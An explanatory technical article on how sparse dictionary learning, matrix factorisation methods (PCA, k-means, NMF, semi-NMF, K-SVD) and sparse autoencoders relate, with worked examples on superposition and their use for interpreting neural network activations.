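# Sparse dictionary learning, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders: how they are linked and what that means for interpreting neural networks

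## What do the three methods share, and why use them on neural networks?

Sparse dictionary learning, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders are methods for rewriting a large table of numbers as the product of two other tables. One holds reusable patterns, and the other holds the amount of each pattern in each data point. Neuroscientists and engineers applied versions of this idea to images and text long before researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, applied it to the networks. In interpretability work, the data points are a network's internal states, and researchers hope the patterns will correspond to what the network represents.

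### One equation

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for each piece of input, such as one token of a text (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. This list is an activation, x, and it helps to picture it as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. In a large language model d runs into the thousands. Running the model over a body of text and storing n activations side by side gives the data matrix X, with d rows and n columns. All three methods approximate this matrix by a product:

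X ≈ DZ

The matrix D is the dictionary. It has d rows and m columns, and each column is an atom, a direction in activation space. By convention every atom has length 1, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficient would leave the product unchanged. The matrix Z has m rows and n columns. Each of its columns is a code, a list z of m coefficients that gives the amount of each atom in one activation. For a single activation the equation reads

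x ≈ Dz = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm,

a weighted sum of atoms. A code is sparse if k, the number of its non-zero entries, is small compared with m. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, so that m is greater than d.

The methods fill in the equation differently:

- Matrix factorisation is the general problem of choosing D and Z so that DZ comes close to X under some constraint, for instance that the atoms stand at right angles or that no entry is negative.
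- Sparse dictionary learning requires every code to have few non-zero entries, and it learns the dictionary and the codes together, solving a separate optimisation problem for the code of each activation (with the dictionary held fixed, that step is sparse coding).
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, whose encoder computes a sparse code from the activation in a single pass and whose decoder multiplies that code by D to rebuild the activation.

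The hidden units of a sparse autoencoder are called latents. Each latent has one decoder column, which is an atom in the same sense as before.

### From photographs to autoencoders

The sparse version of the equation comes from research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to patterns that are small, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. They conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to represent any given natural image, and that a code exploiting this would look like the cortex. With x now standing for an image patch, they minimised a cost of the form

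‖x − Dz‖² + λ·[S(z1) + … + S(zm)].

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S is a function that grows with the size of a coefficient, chosen so that spreading activity over many atoms gives a larger penalty than concentrating it in a few, and λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three choices of S, including the absolute value, and got similar results with all of them. For each patch, the algorithm adjusted the coefficients until the value of the whole expression settled. It then moved the atoms a small step in the direction that lowered this value, averaged over many patches.

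They trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After roughly 400,000 presentations, most atoms had become small oriented patterns at various scales, much like the cortical cells, and the weighted sums accounted for all but about a tenth of the variance in the images. Principal component analysis is a classical factorisation whose atoms are orthogonal and follow the directions of greatest variance. Its patterns stretch across the whole patch and mostly resemble no known cell.

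In the same paper, before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images made from atoms they had chosen, including atoms that were not at right angles to one another. The algorithm recovered those atoms. This check is impossible with photographs because nobody knows the true atoms, or whether there are any, so the learned atoms' likeness to cortical cells had to serve as outside evidence. The check is impossible with a neural network's activations for the same reason.

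The method already allowed overcomplete dictionaries, although 192 atoms for 256 pixels is not overcomplete by a simple count. The follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied overcomplete dictionaries. When atoms overlap and are not independent, a sparse code uses only those needed for a given input, so the code z is no longer a linear function of the input x, although rebuilding x from z is still a weighted sum.

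Non-negative matrix factorisation, which became widely known in 1999, allows no negative entries in D or Z, so patterns can add up but never cancel. On photographs of faces, it produced atoms resembling noses, mouths and other parts, whereas principal component analysis had produced ghostly whole faces. The k-sparse autoencoder, introduced in 2013, is a network that keeps the k largest entries of its hidden layer for each input and sets the rest to zero. By then all the necessary methods were available, but researchers still applied them mostly to images and documents.

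### Why not read the neurons one by one?

The obvious way to find out what a network represents is to look at its neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. A concept is a property of the input that a person could name and that the network may represent, such as a picture containing a dog's snout or a sentence being in French. (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a wider definition that includes reusable units of information for which people have no word.) If each neuron responded to one concept, the list of neurons would already be the list of parts, and a dictionary would be unnecessary.

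Some neurons behave like this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, where many neurons clearly detect curves or other simple shapes. They found such neurons to be rare in large language models. In these models, researchers usually find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, so a reader learns little from knowing that one is active. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on the context.

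In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect the individual numbers to mean anything. Layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately do single out those numbers, but the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no such operation. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. If all of these vectors are multiplied by some invertible matrix, and the weights that read them are multiplied by its inverse, the model behaves exactly as before. Every coordinate has changed, however, so earlier conclusions about what a particular coordinate means no longer hold.

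### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

Under this change of coordinates, each old direction maps to a definite new one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions are the right unit: each concept has a fixed direction in activation space, and an activation is approximately a sparse sum of the directions of the concepts present. In a well-known example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis requires only that the network represent concepts linearly once it has computed them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the concepts themselves are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

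Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts. The strong version takes x ≈ Dz to describe the network itself, so a dictionary exists inside it whether or not anyone has computed it. The evidence they cite supports the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can identify many concepts from activations, and adding a single direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour as intended. They also list representations that do not fit the hypothesis, and regard it as a useful approximation in some settings.

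A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions can grow exponentially with d. Superposition means representing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. If superposition occurs, it produces polysemantic neurons, because directions that outnumber the coordinates must share them.

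Elhage and colleagues built a small network to see whether training would produce this arrangement by itself. The data are lists z of m concept strengths, each equal to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into an activation x = Dz with fewer than m numbers and then computes an estimate of the original list,

ẑ = ReLU(Dᵀx + b),

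where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and b is a learned offset. (In this network the columns of D may have any length, and a column of length near zero means that the network has dropped the concept.) Training minimises the squared error between z and ẑ, with more important concepts weighted more heavily.

When the network has two dimensions for five concepts that are nearly always present, it represents the two most important concepts in directions at right angles and drops the other three, much as principal component analysis would. As the concepts become rarer, it keeps more of them and lets their directions overlap. In runs with twenty concepts and five dimensions, the additional concepts at first arrive in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, and other geometric arrangements follow as concepts become rarer still. Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear and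 keeps only the most important concepts, one for each dimension, no matter how rare they are.

So superposition can arise, at least in a very small network trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers still disagree about whether superposition causes neurons in large language models to be polysemantic.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

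A case with two neurons and three concepts is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a network represents whether a text is in French, whether it is a legal text and whether it contains numbers, with one atom for each, at angles of 120 degrees:

| Concept | Atom |
|---|---|
| French | d1 = (1, 0) |
| Legal | d2 = (−0.5, 0.866) |
| Numbers | d3 = (−0.5, −0.866) |

For a text that is strongly French (2), somewhat legal (1) and free of numbers (0), the activation is

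x = 2·d1 + 1·d2 = (1.5, 0.866),

and its true code is (2, 1, 0). Written out for any code, the two neurons are

first neuron = z1 − 0.5·z2 − 0.5·z3
second neuron = 0.866·z2 − 0.866·z3.

Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up for French and down for legal language and numbers. Its value of 1.5 could come from French at strength 1.5 alone, or from French at strength 2 with some numbers. The second goes up for legal language and down for numbers, so it can stay at zero on a legal text full of numbers.

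Reading along the atoms instead of the neurons helps, but not completely. Zhao gives the general formula for what comes out when one projects an activation onto atom i, that is, takes the inner product of the two:

di·x = zi + the sum, over all other atoms j, of (di·dj)·zj.

The first part is the wanted coefficient and the rest is interference. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. In the example, every pair of atoms has an inner product of −0.5, so the coherence is 0.5, the lowest possible for three directions in a plane.

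If a text contains only one concept, such as French at strength 2, the three projections are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU removes the negative values and leaves (2, 0, 0), which is correct. By symmetry the same works for the other two concepts, so in this sense three concepts fit in two dimensions. For the mixed text x, the projections are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. French comes out too weak, and legal language comes out as zero even though it is present, because the interference from French (−0.5 times 2) cancels it. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the atoms sum to zero and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore causes little error only when few concepts are active together.

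### Why an overcomplete sparse dictionary

If both hypotheses hold and a researcher has the activations but not the atoms, a factorisation with orthogonal atoms cannot recover them all. In the example, it could return at most two directions, but there are three concepts to find, so the dictionary has to be overcomplete.

However, an overcomplete dictionary does not determine a unique code. The three atoms above sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients changes nothing, and (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1), (1, 0, −1) and infinitely many other codes all rebuild x exactly. We therefore need a rule for choosing one. If concepts really are rare, preferring codes with few non-zero entries matches how the activations arose. In this example we must also rule out negative coefficients, because (1, 0, −1) has as many zeros as the true code, and a text cannot be French to a negative degree.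 Then (2, 1, 0) is the only code with fewer than three non-zero entries.

Olshausen and Field had studied this same setting, with photographs instead of activations. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models. They chose autoencoders over the older algorithms largely because of scale. Barez and colleagues note that the older methods usually run an optimisation for every activation, which is impractical for the amount of data a modern language model produces, whereas an encoder needs only one pass. By 2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters and extracted dictionaries with millions of atoms. Barez and colleagues report that many of these atoms respond to a much narrower range of inputs than single neurons do, and that intervening on some of them changes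 what the model does.

### Describing activations and naming parts

A dictionary can rebuild the activations well from few atoms at a time without being the network's own, as the example shows. If the atoms are the two neurons themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither stands for a concept, but together they rebuild x = (1.5, 0.866) exactly. They use two non-zero coefficients, the same number as the true code, and the coefficients have a smaller sum, 2.366 against 3. A penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients would therefore favour them on this activation. The true dictionary gains an advantage only over many activations, and only if texts with a single concept are common enough, because a purely legal text needs one true atom but both neurons. Zhao accordingly treats the output of a sparse autoencoder as a proposed coordinate system that still needs testing, not as the unique set of directions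 in which the network represents things.

Even if a method finds the right directions, the network may not use them. Suppose the next layer in the example takes input only from the first neuron. Legal language and numbers lower that neuron's activation by the same amount, so replacing one with the other changes nothing the network does afterwards. A dictionary with three atoms would describe the activations perfectly, and each atom would match a real property of the text, but the network's later computation would not distinguish legal language from numbers. Zhao makes the same point about linear classifiers, which can detect a concept that the model never uses.

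The word "feature" tends to obscure this gap because writers use it for different things. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean a property of the input to which a network responds. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a structure in activation space that must both predict a concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour connected with it. A factorisation gives only a learned atom and its coefficient, which is less than either definition requires. Calling this a feature is harmless as long as writers treat its match with a concept and its role in the network as separate claims. The claim about its role needs evidence from outside the factorisation, such as a test of whether changing the coefficient changes the network's output.

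## Which constraint makes which factorisation?

All three methods minimise the squared error ‖X − DZ‖², summed over every entry of the data matrix. Without a further constraint, this problem has a useless solution. If the dictionary has at least as many atoms as the activation has dimensions, the neurons can serve as the atoms and the activations as their own codes, and the error is zero. What a factorisation reveals about the data therefore depends on the constraint. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) expresses four methods for finding concepts in vision models as this problem under four different constraints. Other familiar methods fit the same scheme.

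### One constraint at a time

Suppose first that the number of atoms m is smaller than d. The product DZ then has rank at most m, so all the reconstructed activations lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the subspace with the smallest reconstruction error, usually after subtracting the mean activation. The rank limit determines only the subspace, because applying any invertible mixing to the atoms and its inverse to the codes leaves DZ unchanged. To determine the atoms as well, PCA requires them to be orthogonal and orders them by variance. Its code is z = Dᵀx, whose entries are inner products that can have either sign and are almost never exactly zero.

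k-means clustering constrains the codes instead. One entry of each code is 1 and all the others are 0, so the method rebuilds every activation as a copy of one atom. The best atom for a group of activations is their mean, and here the atoms keep whatever length that mean has. If the single non-zero entry may take any value, the result is 1-sparse coding, which engineers know as gain-shape vector quantisation: the atom gives the direction and the coefficient gives the magnitude.

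Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries in both D and Z. Many coefficients are exactly zero as a result, but the constraint doesn't fix how many. If the rows of Z must also be orthogonal, no two atoms can be active on the same activation, because the inner product of two rows is a sum of non-negative terms and is zero only if every term is zero. NMF then becomes a form of clustering in which each activation is assigned to at most one atom, with a coefficient of any non-negative size.

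NMF cannot fit data that contain negative numbers, and most activations in language models do. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing to remove the negative values may distort the geometry of the activation space. Semi-NMF requires Z but not D to be non-negative, so atoms can have entries of either sign but can only be added.

Sparse coding either limits each code to k non-zero entries or adds a penalty of λ times the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute coefficients. Neither version requires m to be smaller than d, so the dictionary can be overcomplete. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) combines constraints by adding an L1 penalty on the codes to semi-NMF, on the grounds that only a few concepts should be present in any one sample.

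Archetypal analysis requires each atom to be a convex combination of data points, which is a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps every atom inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations, although parts of that region may hold no activations. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders to make their dictionaries more stable.

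| Constraint | Method | Code of one activation |
|---|---|---|
| m < d, orthogonal atoms | PCA | Dense, either sign, a linear function of x |
| One entry equal to 1, the rest 0 | k-means | The choice of one atom |
| One non-zero entry, unit-length atoms | 1-sparse coding | One atom and a magnitude |
| D ≥ 0 and Z ≥ 0 | NMF | Non-negative, often with many zeros |
| Z ≥ 0 | Semi-NMF | Non-negative |
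| At most k non-zero entries, or an L1 penalty; unit-length atoms | Sparse coding | Few non-zero entries, either sign |
| Atoms are convex combinations of data points | Archetypal analysis | Non-negative; in the classical version it sums to 1 |
| Z is the output of an encoder network and has few non-zero entries | Sparse autoencoder | Few non-zero entries, usually non-negative |

The last row is the only one that also restricts how the codes depend on the activations. In every other row except PCA, finding a code means solving an optimisation problem.

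### Six points in a plane

The French, legal and numbers example shows what these constraints do. Its atoms are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.866). If three texts each contain a different single concept at strength 2, the data are 2·d1, 2·d2 and 2·d3.

The mean of these points is zero, and their average squared projection is 2 along every direction in the plane, so PCA has no preferred axes. With one atom, PCA loses half of the total squared length whatever the atom's direction. With two, it fits perfectly using any pair of perpendicular axes. NMF fits badly because it can't produce negative coordinates. Its best approximation replaces them with zero, which leaves an error of 5 out of a total squared length of 12. Both k-means with three centres and 1-sparse coding with three atoms fit exactly.

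Adding weaker versions of the same texts, at d1, d2 and d3, keeps the spread equal in all directions, so PCA gains nothing. k-means has to assign each pair of points, such as 2·d1 and d1, to one centre, in this case 1.5·d1. Every point is then 0.5 from its centre, which gives a total squared error of 1.5 out of 15. An exact fit would need six centres. 1-sparse coding still fits exactly with three atoms, using the coefficients 2 and 1. A text that mixes French and legal language, such as the earlier x = 2·d1 + d2, needs a second non-zero coefficient.

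Semi-NMF also fits all six points exactly with the atoms d1, d2 and d3, but it fits just as well with −d1, −d2 and −d3. Since the three atoms sum to zero, 2·d1 equals 2·(−d2) + 2·(−d3), which describes a French text as "not legal" plus "not numbers". Non-negativity allows this second code, but a sparsity constraint can rule it out because it has two non-zero entries instead of one and its coefficients sum to 4 instead of 2.

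### Where the L1 penalty comes from

The L1 penalty looks like a convenient device for producing zeros, but it also follows from a probabilistic model. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, lay out the argument while reviewing earlier work, including that of Olshausen and Field. Assume that each activation is a weighted sum of atoms plus noise,

x = Dz + v,

where every entry of v is Gaussian with variance σ². For a given code, the probability density of the activation is then

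p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²).

Assume also that, before anyone sees x, the coefficients are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian:

p(z) ∝ exp(−μ·(|z1| + … + |zm|)).

By Bayes' rule, the density of the code given the activation is proportional to the product of the two. Maximum a posteriori inference picks the code at which this product is highest. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum, and multiplying by 2σ² gives

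‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with λ = 2σ²μ.

The noise and μ now determine the weight of the penalty, which increases with both. μ is large if coefficients are typically small. An exponential prior, which allows only positive values, leads to the same expression with the added condition z ≥ 0. This is the problem that the multimodal framework solves for each new input. A Gaussian prior would instead penalise the squares of the coefficients, and the codes would be dense. This is because the slope of a square approaches zero as the coefficient does, so removing a small coefficient barely reduces the penalty, whereas the slope of the absolute value stays the same however small the coefficient gets.

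Codes drawn from a Laplace prior are not sparse in the sense of having many zeros, because a Laplace variable has zero probability of being exactly zero. The fitted codes contain zeros because the method uses only the peak of the posterior. The L1 penalty is thus a tractable approximation to the belief that most concepts are absent. The usual likelihood for a whole dataset also treats the activations as independent draws, which is doubtful for neighbouring tokens of one text.

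Learning the dictionary introduces a second approximation. Ideally, D would make the observed activations as probable as possible, but finding such a D requires an integral over all the codes that could have produced each activation. As Aharon and colleagues explain, this integral is hard to evaluate, so Olshausen and Field replaced it with the maximum value of its integrand. The task is then to choose D and all the codes together to minimise the sum of the penalised errors.

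In this form, the atoms need a limit on their length. Rebuilding 2·d1 with an atom of length 1 takes a coefficient of 2 and incurs a penalty of 2λ. With an atom of length 100, the coefficient is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.02λ for the same reconstruction. Without a limit, the minimisation would therefore lengthen the atoms indefinitely, and the penalty would shrink towards zero. By convention, every atom has length 1, which prevents this and ensures that equal contributions from different atoms incur equal penalties. A limit on the number of non-zero entries does not have this problem, because rescaling leaves zeros as zeros.

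A length limit is needed partly because the second approximation replaces the full integral with the integrand's peak value. With long atoms, the model spreads its probability over a wider range of activations. This lowers the integral, but the peak value does not reflect it. Lewicki and Sejnowski kept the integral by approximating the posterior as a Gaussian, and Aharon and colleagues note that this removes the need for rescaling.

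### Alternating minimisation and K-SVD

The error contains the product of two unknown matrices, so minimising it over both at once is not a convex problem, and an algorithm can converge to a suboptimal solution. Finding one matrix is easier when the other is held fixed, so nearly all dictionary learning algorithms alternate between updating one and updating the other.

The sparse coding step fixes D and finds a code for each activation. With an L1 penalty, this is a convex problem. Finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard, so people use approximate methods such as orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the part of the activation not yet explained, recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and repeats until it has k atoms.

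In the dictionary step, Z is fixed. The small step that Olshausen and Field took is

D ← D + η·(X − DZ)Zᵀ,

with η as the step size. The method of optimal directions, by Engan and colleagues, jumps straight to the least-squares solution,

D ← XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

Aharon and colleagues show that, with the codes held fixed, infinitely many small gradient steps on the dictionary lead to the same update as the method of optimal directions (MOD). Both methods then rescale the atoms.

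K-SVD, their own algorithm, updates one atom at a time and changes its coefficients along with it. The name combines K, their symbol for the number of atoms, with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the best approximation of a matrix by a single column times a single row. One round runs as follows:

1. With the current dictionary, compute a code with at most k non-zero entries for every activation, using any pursuit method.
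2. Take one atom, dj, and collect the activations whose codes use it.
3. From each of these activations, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms. What remains is the part that dj has to explain.
4. Apply the SVD to this matrix of remainders. The leading direction becomes the new dj, already of unit length, and the matching row of numbers replaces the old coefficients of dj.
5. Do the same for the next atom, using the coefficients just computed, until every atom has had its turn. Then return to the sparse coding step.

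The update must include only the activations that already use the atom, because otherwise the SVD would give almost every activation a non-zero coefficient and the codes would no longer be sparse. Aharon and colleagues say that updating the atom and its coefficients together speeds up convergence.

k-means is the special case in which each code has one non-zero entry and that entry must be 1. The sparse coding step then reduces to assigning each activation to its nearest centre. No other atom contributes, so there is nothing to subtract, and with the coefficients stuck at 1 the best new atom is the mean of the group. If we free the coefficient, the mean gives way to the leading direction.

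If the three starting atoms for the six points have unit length and are each turned 20 degrees away from the true direction, the sparse coding step still groups 2·d1 with d1, and does the same for the other pairs. The two points in the d1 group lie on one line through the origin, so the SVD returns d1 with coefficients 2 and 1. The same happens in the other two groups, so a single round recovers the whole dictionary. The k-means update on the d1 group returns 1.5·d1 and stops there. Both algorithms take longer on real activations, where groups overlap and the first assignments are often wrong.

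K-SVD does not constrain signs, so it could replace d1 with −d1 and use negative coefficients. *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* presents a non-negative version.

### PCA, k-means and NMF on vision networks

Fel and colleagues compared three of these factorisations on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. They factorised ten ImageNet classes separately, using 16,000 images for each. Each class has a small dictionary, but the dictionaries of all classes combined are overcomplete.

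For ResNet50 the averages were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the codes | Instability of the atoms | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Fel and colleagues define their sparsity score as the share of non-zero entries, but the scores of 0 for PCA and 0.95 for k-means only make sense as shares of zeros. To measure instability, they extracted atoms from different subsets of the images, matched the atoms as well as possible and compared their directions. The last column measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from the closest real one.

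PCA has the smallest error on all three networks, as theory requires, and its atoms change the most between subsets. A likely reason is that when the variance is nearly equal along several directions, small changes in the data can rotate the axes a long way. Equal variance also left PCA without preferred axes in the six-point example. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative activations in a layer where the network produces only positive ones. Because PCA selects directions by their variance, it may miss a concept present in every image of a class, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs.

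NMF ranks second on error, sparsity and stability for every network. Fel and colleagues prefer it as the best compromise, partly because earlier studies with human subjects had found its atoms easy to interpret. That preference depends on how the criteria are weighted, and none of the scores measures whether an atom matches a concept. They also trained an autoencoder with a three-layer encoder and ten latents, but showed its concepts only for the class "rabbit" and left it out of the numerical comparison.

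As a second step, Fel and colleagues measured how much the classifier relies on each atom. At the penultimate layer this is simple, because the score of a class is a linear function of the activation, w·x + b. Replacing x by Dz gives

score ≈ z1·(w·d1) + … + zm·(w·dm) + b,

so each atom's contribution is its coefficient times a fixed number. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel contributed most in about 90% of the images. Among images where a pile of round yellow objects contributed most, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. In earlier layers the rest of the network is nonlinear and the score no longer splits into separate contributions like this.

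### Semi-NMF on the neurons of language models

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of language models. Each block computes a vector x of neuron activations, applying a nonlinearity to each entry separately, and adds Wx to the residual stream, where W is a fixed weight matrix. An atom d in the space of neurons is therefore a pattern of neurons that fire together, and Wd is the direction this pattern adds to the residual stream.

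Their algorithm alternates between updating the dictionary and the codes, like those above. The dictionary update is the method of optimal directions with a small constant added for numerical stability. The code update multiplies each coefficient by the square root of a ratio of two non-negative terms, so no coefficient can change sign. The numerator minus the denominator is the matching entry of Dᵀ(X − DZ), the inner product of the atom with the residual. A coefficient therefore grows if using more of its atom would reduce the error, and shrinks if using less would.

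The sparsity constraint usually applies to the codes, but Shafran and colleagues apply it to the atoms. After each update, they keep only the largest 1% of the entries in every atom (5% for the small model GPT-2) and set the rest to zero, so each atom involves few neurons. The codes only have to be non-negative. The dictionary has 100 to 400 atoms, far fewer than the neurons in a block, so it is not overcomplete. The method uses the same equation as a sparse autoencoder but makes a different assumption about the network, namely that small groups of neurons build concepts.

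The data were 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. For each atom, GPT-4o-mini also described what the tokens most strongly associated with that atom had in common, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The detection score is the logarithm of the atom's average similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to the others. More than three quarters of the atoms scored above zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last, where the standard deviation was 0.62.

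In a steering test, Shafran and colleagues added each atom's direction to the model while it continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini graded the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. They report that semi-NMF beat sparse autoencoders at every layer they tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. Semi-NMF was about as good as the public autoencoders at detection. The steering scores were low in absolute terms. In Llama, the combined grade for concept and fluency averaged between 0.10 and 0.45, depending on the layer.

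Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and neither comparison was even. The first kind had 100 latents and trained on the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF, which is very little data for a neural network. They trained 252 of these and describe a persistent trade-off between latents that fired too often and latents that never fired. The second kind were large public autoencoders trained on the outputs of MLP blocks. They drew 100 latents from these at random, while the semi-NMF atoms came from text written around a short list of clear concepts. So a factorisation that needs little compute can find directions that steer a model when the dataset is small and focused, but Shafran and colleagues left dictionaries with thousands of atoms to future work. Barez and colleagues likewise describe semi-NMF as competitive in small evaluations and note that large-scale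 comparisons are still limited.

Because each atom is a list of a few neurons, one can also compare atoms neuron by neuron. The atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised the score of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of the other names in 40 of 42 cases. An orthogonal factorisation could not have represented the days this way, because atoms that share a positive core are not orthogonal.

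### Cones of concepts

With non-negative codes, a dictionary can rebuild only the activations in a cone, the set of all sums of its atoms with non-negative weights. If coefficients could take either sign, it could rebuild every activation in the subspace the atoms span. In the earlier example, the cone of d1 and d2 is the wedge between them, and adding d3 makes it the whole plane.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use this to connect sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that must first score an input on concepts labelled by people, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those scores alone. Each concept has a direction w in activation space and a score between 0 and 1, so the directions generate a cone too. On this view, supervision and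 sparsity are two ways of choosing a cone. (Rocchi and colleagues also list PCA among the methods they unify, but its coefficients can be negative, so it generates a subspace.)

The shared geometry makes the analogy look closer than it is. A weighted sum of a sparse autoencoder's atoms has to reconstruct the activation, while a bottleneck model's directions only have to detect concepts. When atoms overlap, these tasks require different directions. For example, the atom for legal language is (−0.5, 0.866), but detecting legal language without interference from French requires the direction (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the French atom d1.

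Rocchi and colleagues turned the idea into a test of sparse autoencoders. For each direction w of a bottleneck model, they looked for a sparse non-negative combination of the autoencoder's atoms to approximate it. Coverage is the squared length of these approximations divided by that of the original directions. They also measured R², the share of the variation in the concept scores that a linear function of the autoencoder's codes can predict. As a control, they computed both measures for autoencoders with random, untrained weights. The tests used three vision networks and two image datasets, ImageNet and CUB (bird photographs).

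Coverage failed the control, because random autoencoders scored between 0.87 and 0.91 on ImageNet while trained ones scored between 0.01 and 0.17. The plane example suggests a reason. Any three directions that surround the origin generate the whole plane, whatever they stand for, and a large set of scattered directions comes close to doing the same in a larger space. R² did better on ImageNet, where trained autoencoders scored 0.71 to 0.77 and random ones 0.20 to 0.32. The gap was much narrower on the bird photographs, where trained autoencoders scored 0.81 to 0.96 and random ones 0.71 to 0.85.

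Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting any of their measures on its own, and the advice applies to their own comparison of autoencoder designs. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard sparse autoencoder reached a coverage of 0.73, while one that keeps only the k largest latents reached 0.25. They count this in favour of the standard design, but random weights scored 0.65 on the same network and images.

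## How does a sparse autoencoder follow from sparse coding?

Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem to find each code, whereas a sparse autoencoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinearity. The autoencoder's encoder is a standard sparse coding algorithm stopped after its first step.

### One gradient step

Suppose the dictionary D is fixed and we want a sparse, non-negative code for one activation x. The problem is to minimise

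½‖x − Dz‖² + λ·(z1 + … + zm), with every zi ≥ 0.

For non-negative codes the sum of the coefficients is the L1 norm, so this is the penalised problem from before. (The factor ½ simplifies the derivative and only changes the scale of λ.) The gradient with respect to z is

−Dᵀ(x − Dz) + λ,

where λ is added to every entry. The vector x − Dz is the residual, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained. Projected gradient descent takes a step of size η against the gradient and then replaces every negative coefficient by zero:

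z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ)).

A coefficient grows if the inner product of its atom with the residual is greater than λ, and shrinks if it is smaller. At the start z is zero and the residual is the whole activation, so the first step gives

z = ReLU(η(Dᵀx − λ)).

This is the encoder of a small sparse autoencoder. Its weights are ηDᵀ, and its bias is −ηλ for every latent. Such an encoder has tied weights, meaning that it reuses the decoder's matrix. Each latent fires only if the activation's projection onto its atom is greater than λ.

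In the earlier example, the text that is French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1 has the activation x = (1.5, 0.866). With η = 2/3 and λ = 0, the iteration runs as follows:

| Step | French | Legal | Numbers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

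At the first step, interference from French again hides the legal language. After the algorithm subtracts some of the French atom, the residual points partly along the legal atom, so the second step detects it. From then on, the distance to the true code shrinks by a third at each step. An encoder that stops after the first step never computes a residual.

With λ = 0, the code (3, 2, 1) would fit just as well as (2, 1, 0). The iteration reaches the smaller code because it starts from zero and the residual never points towards the numbers atom.

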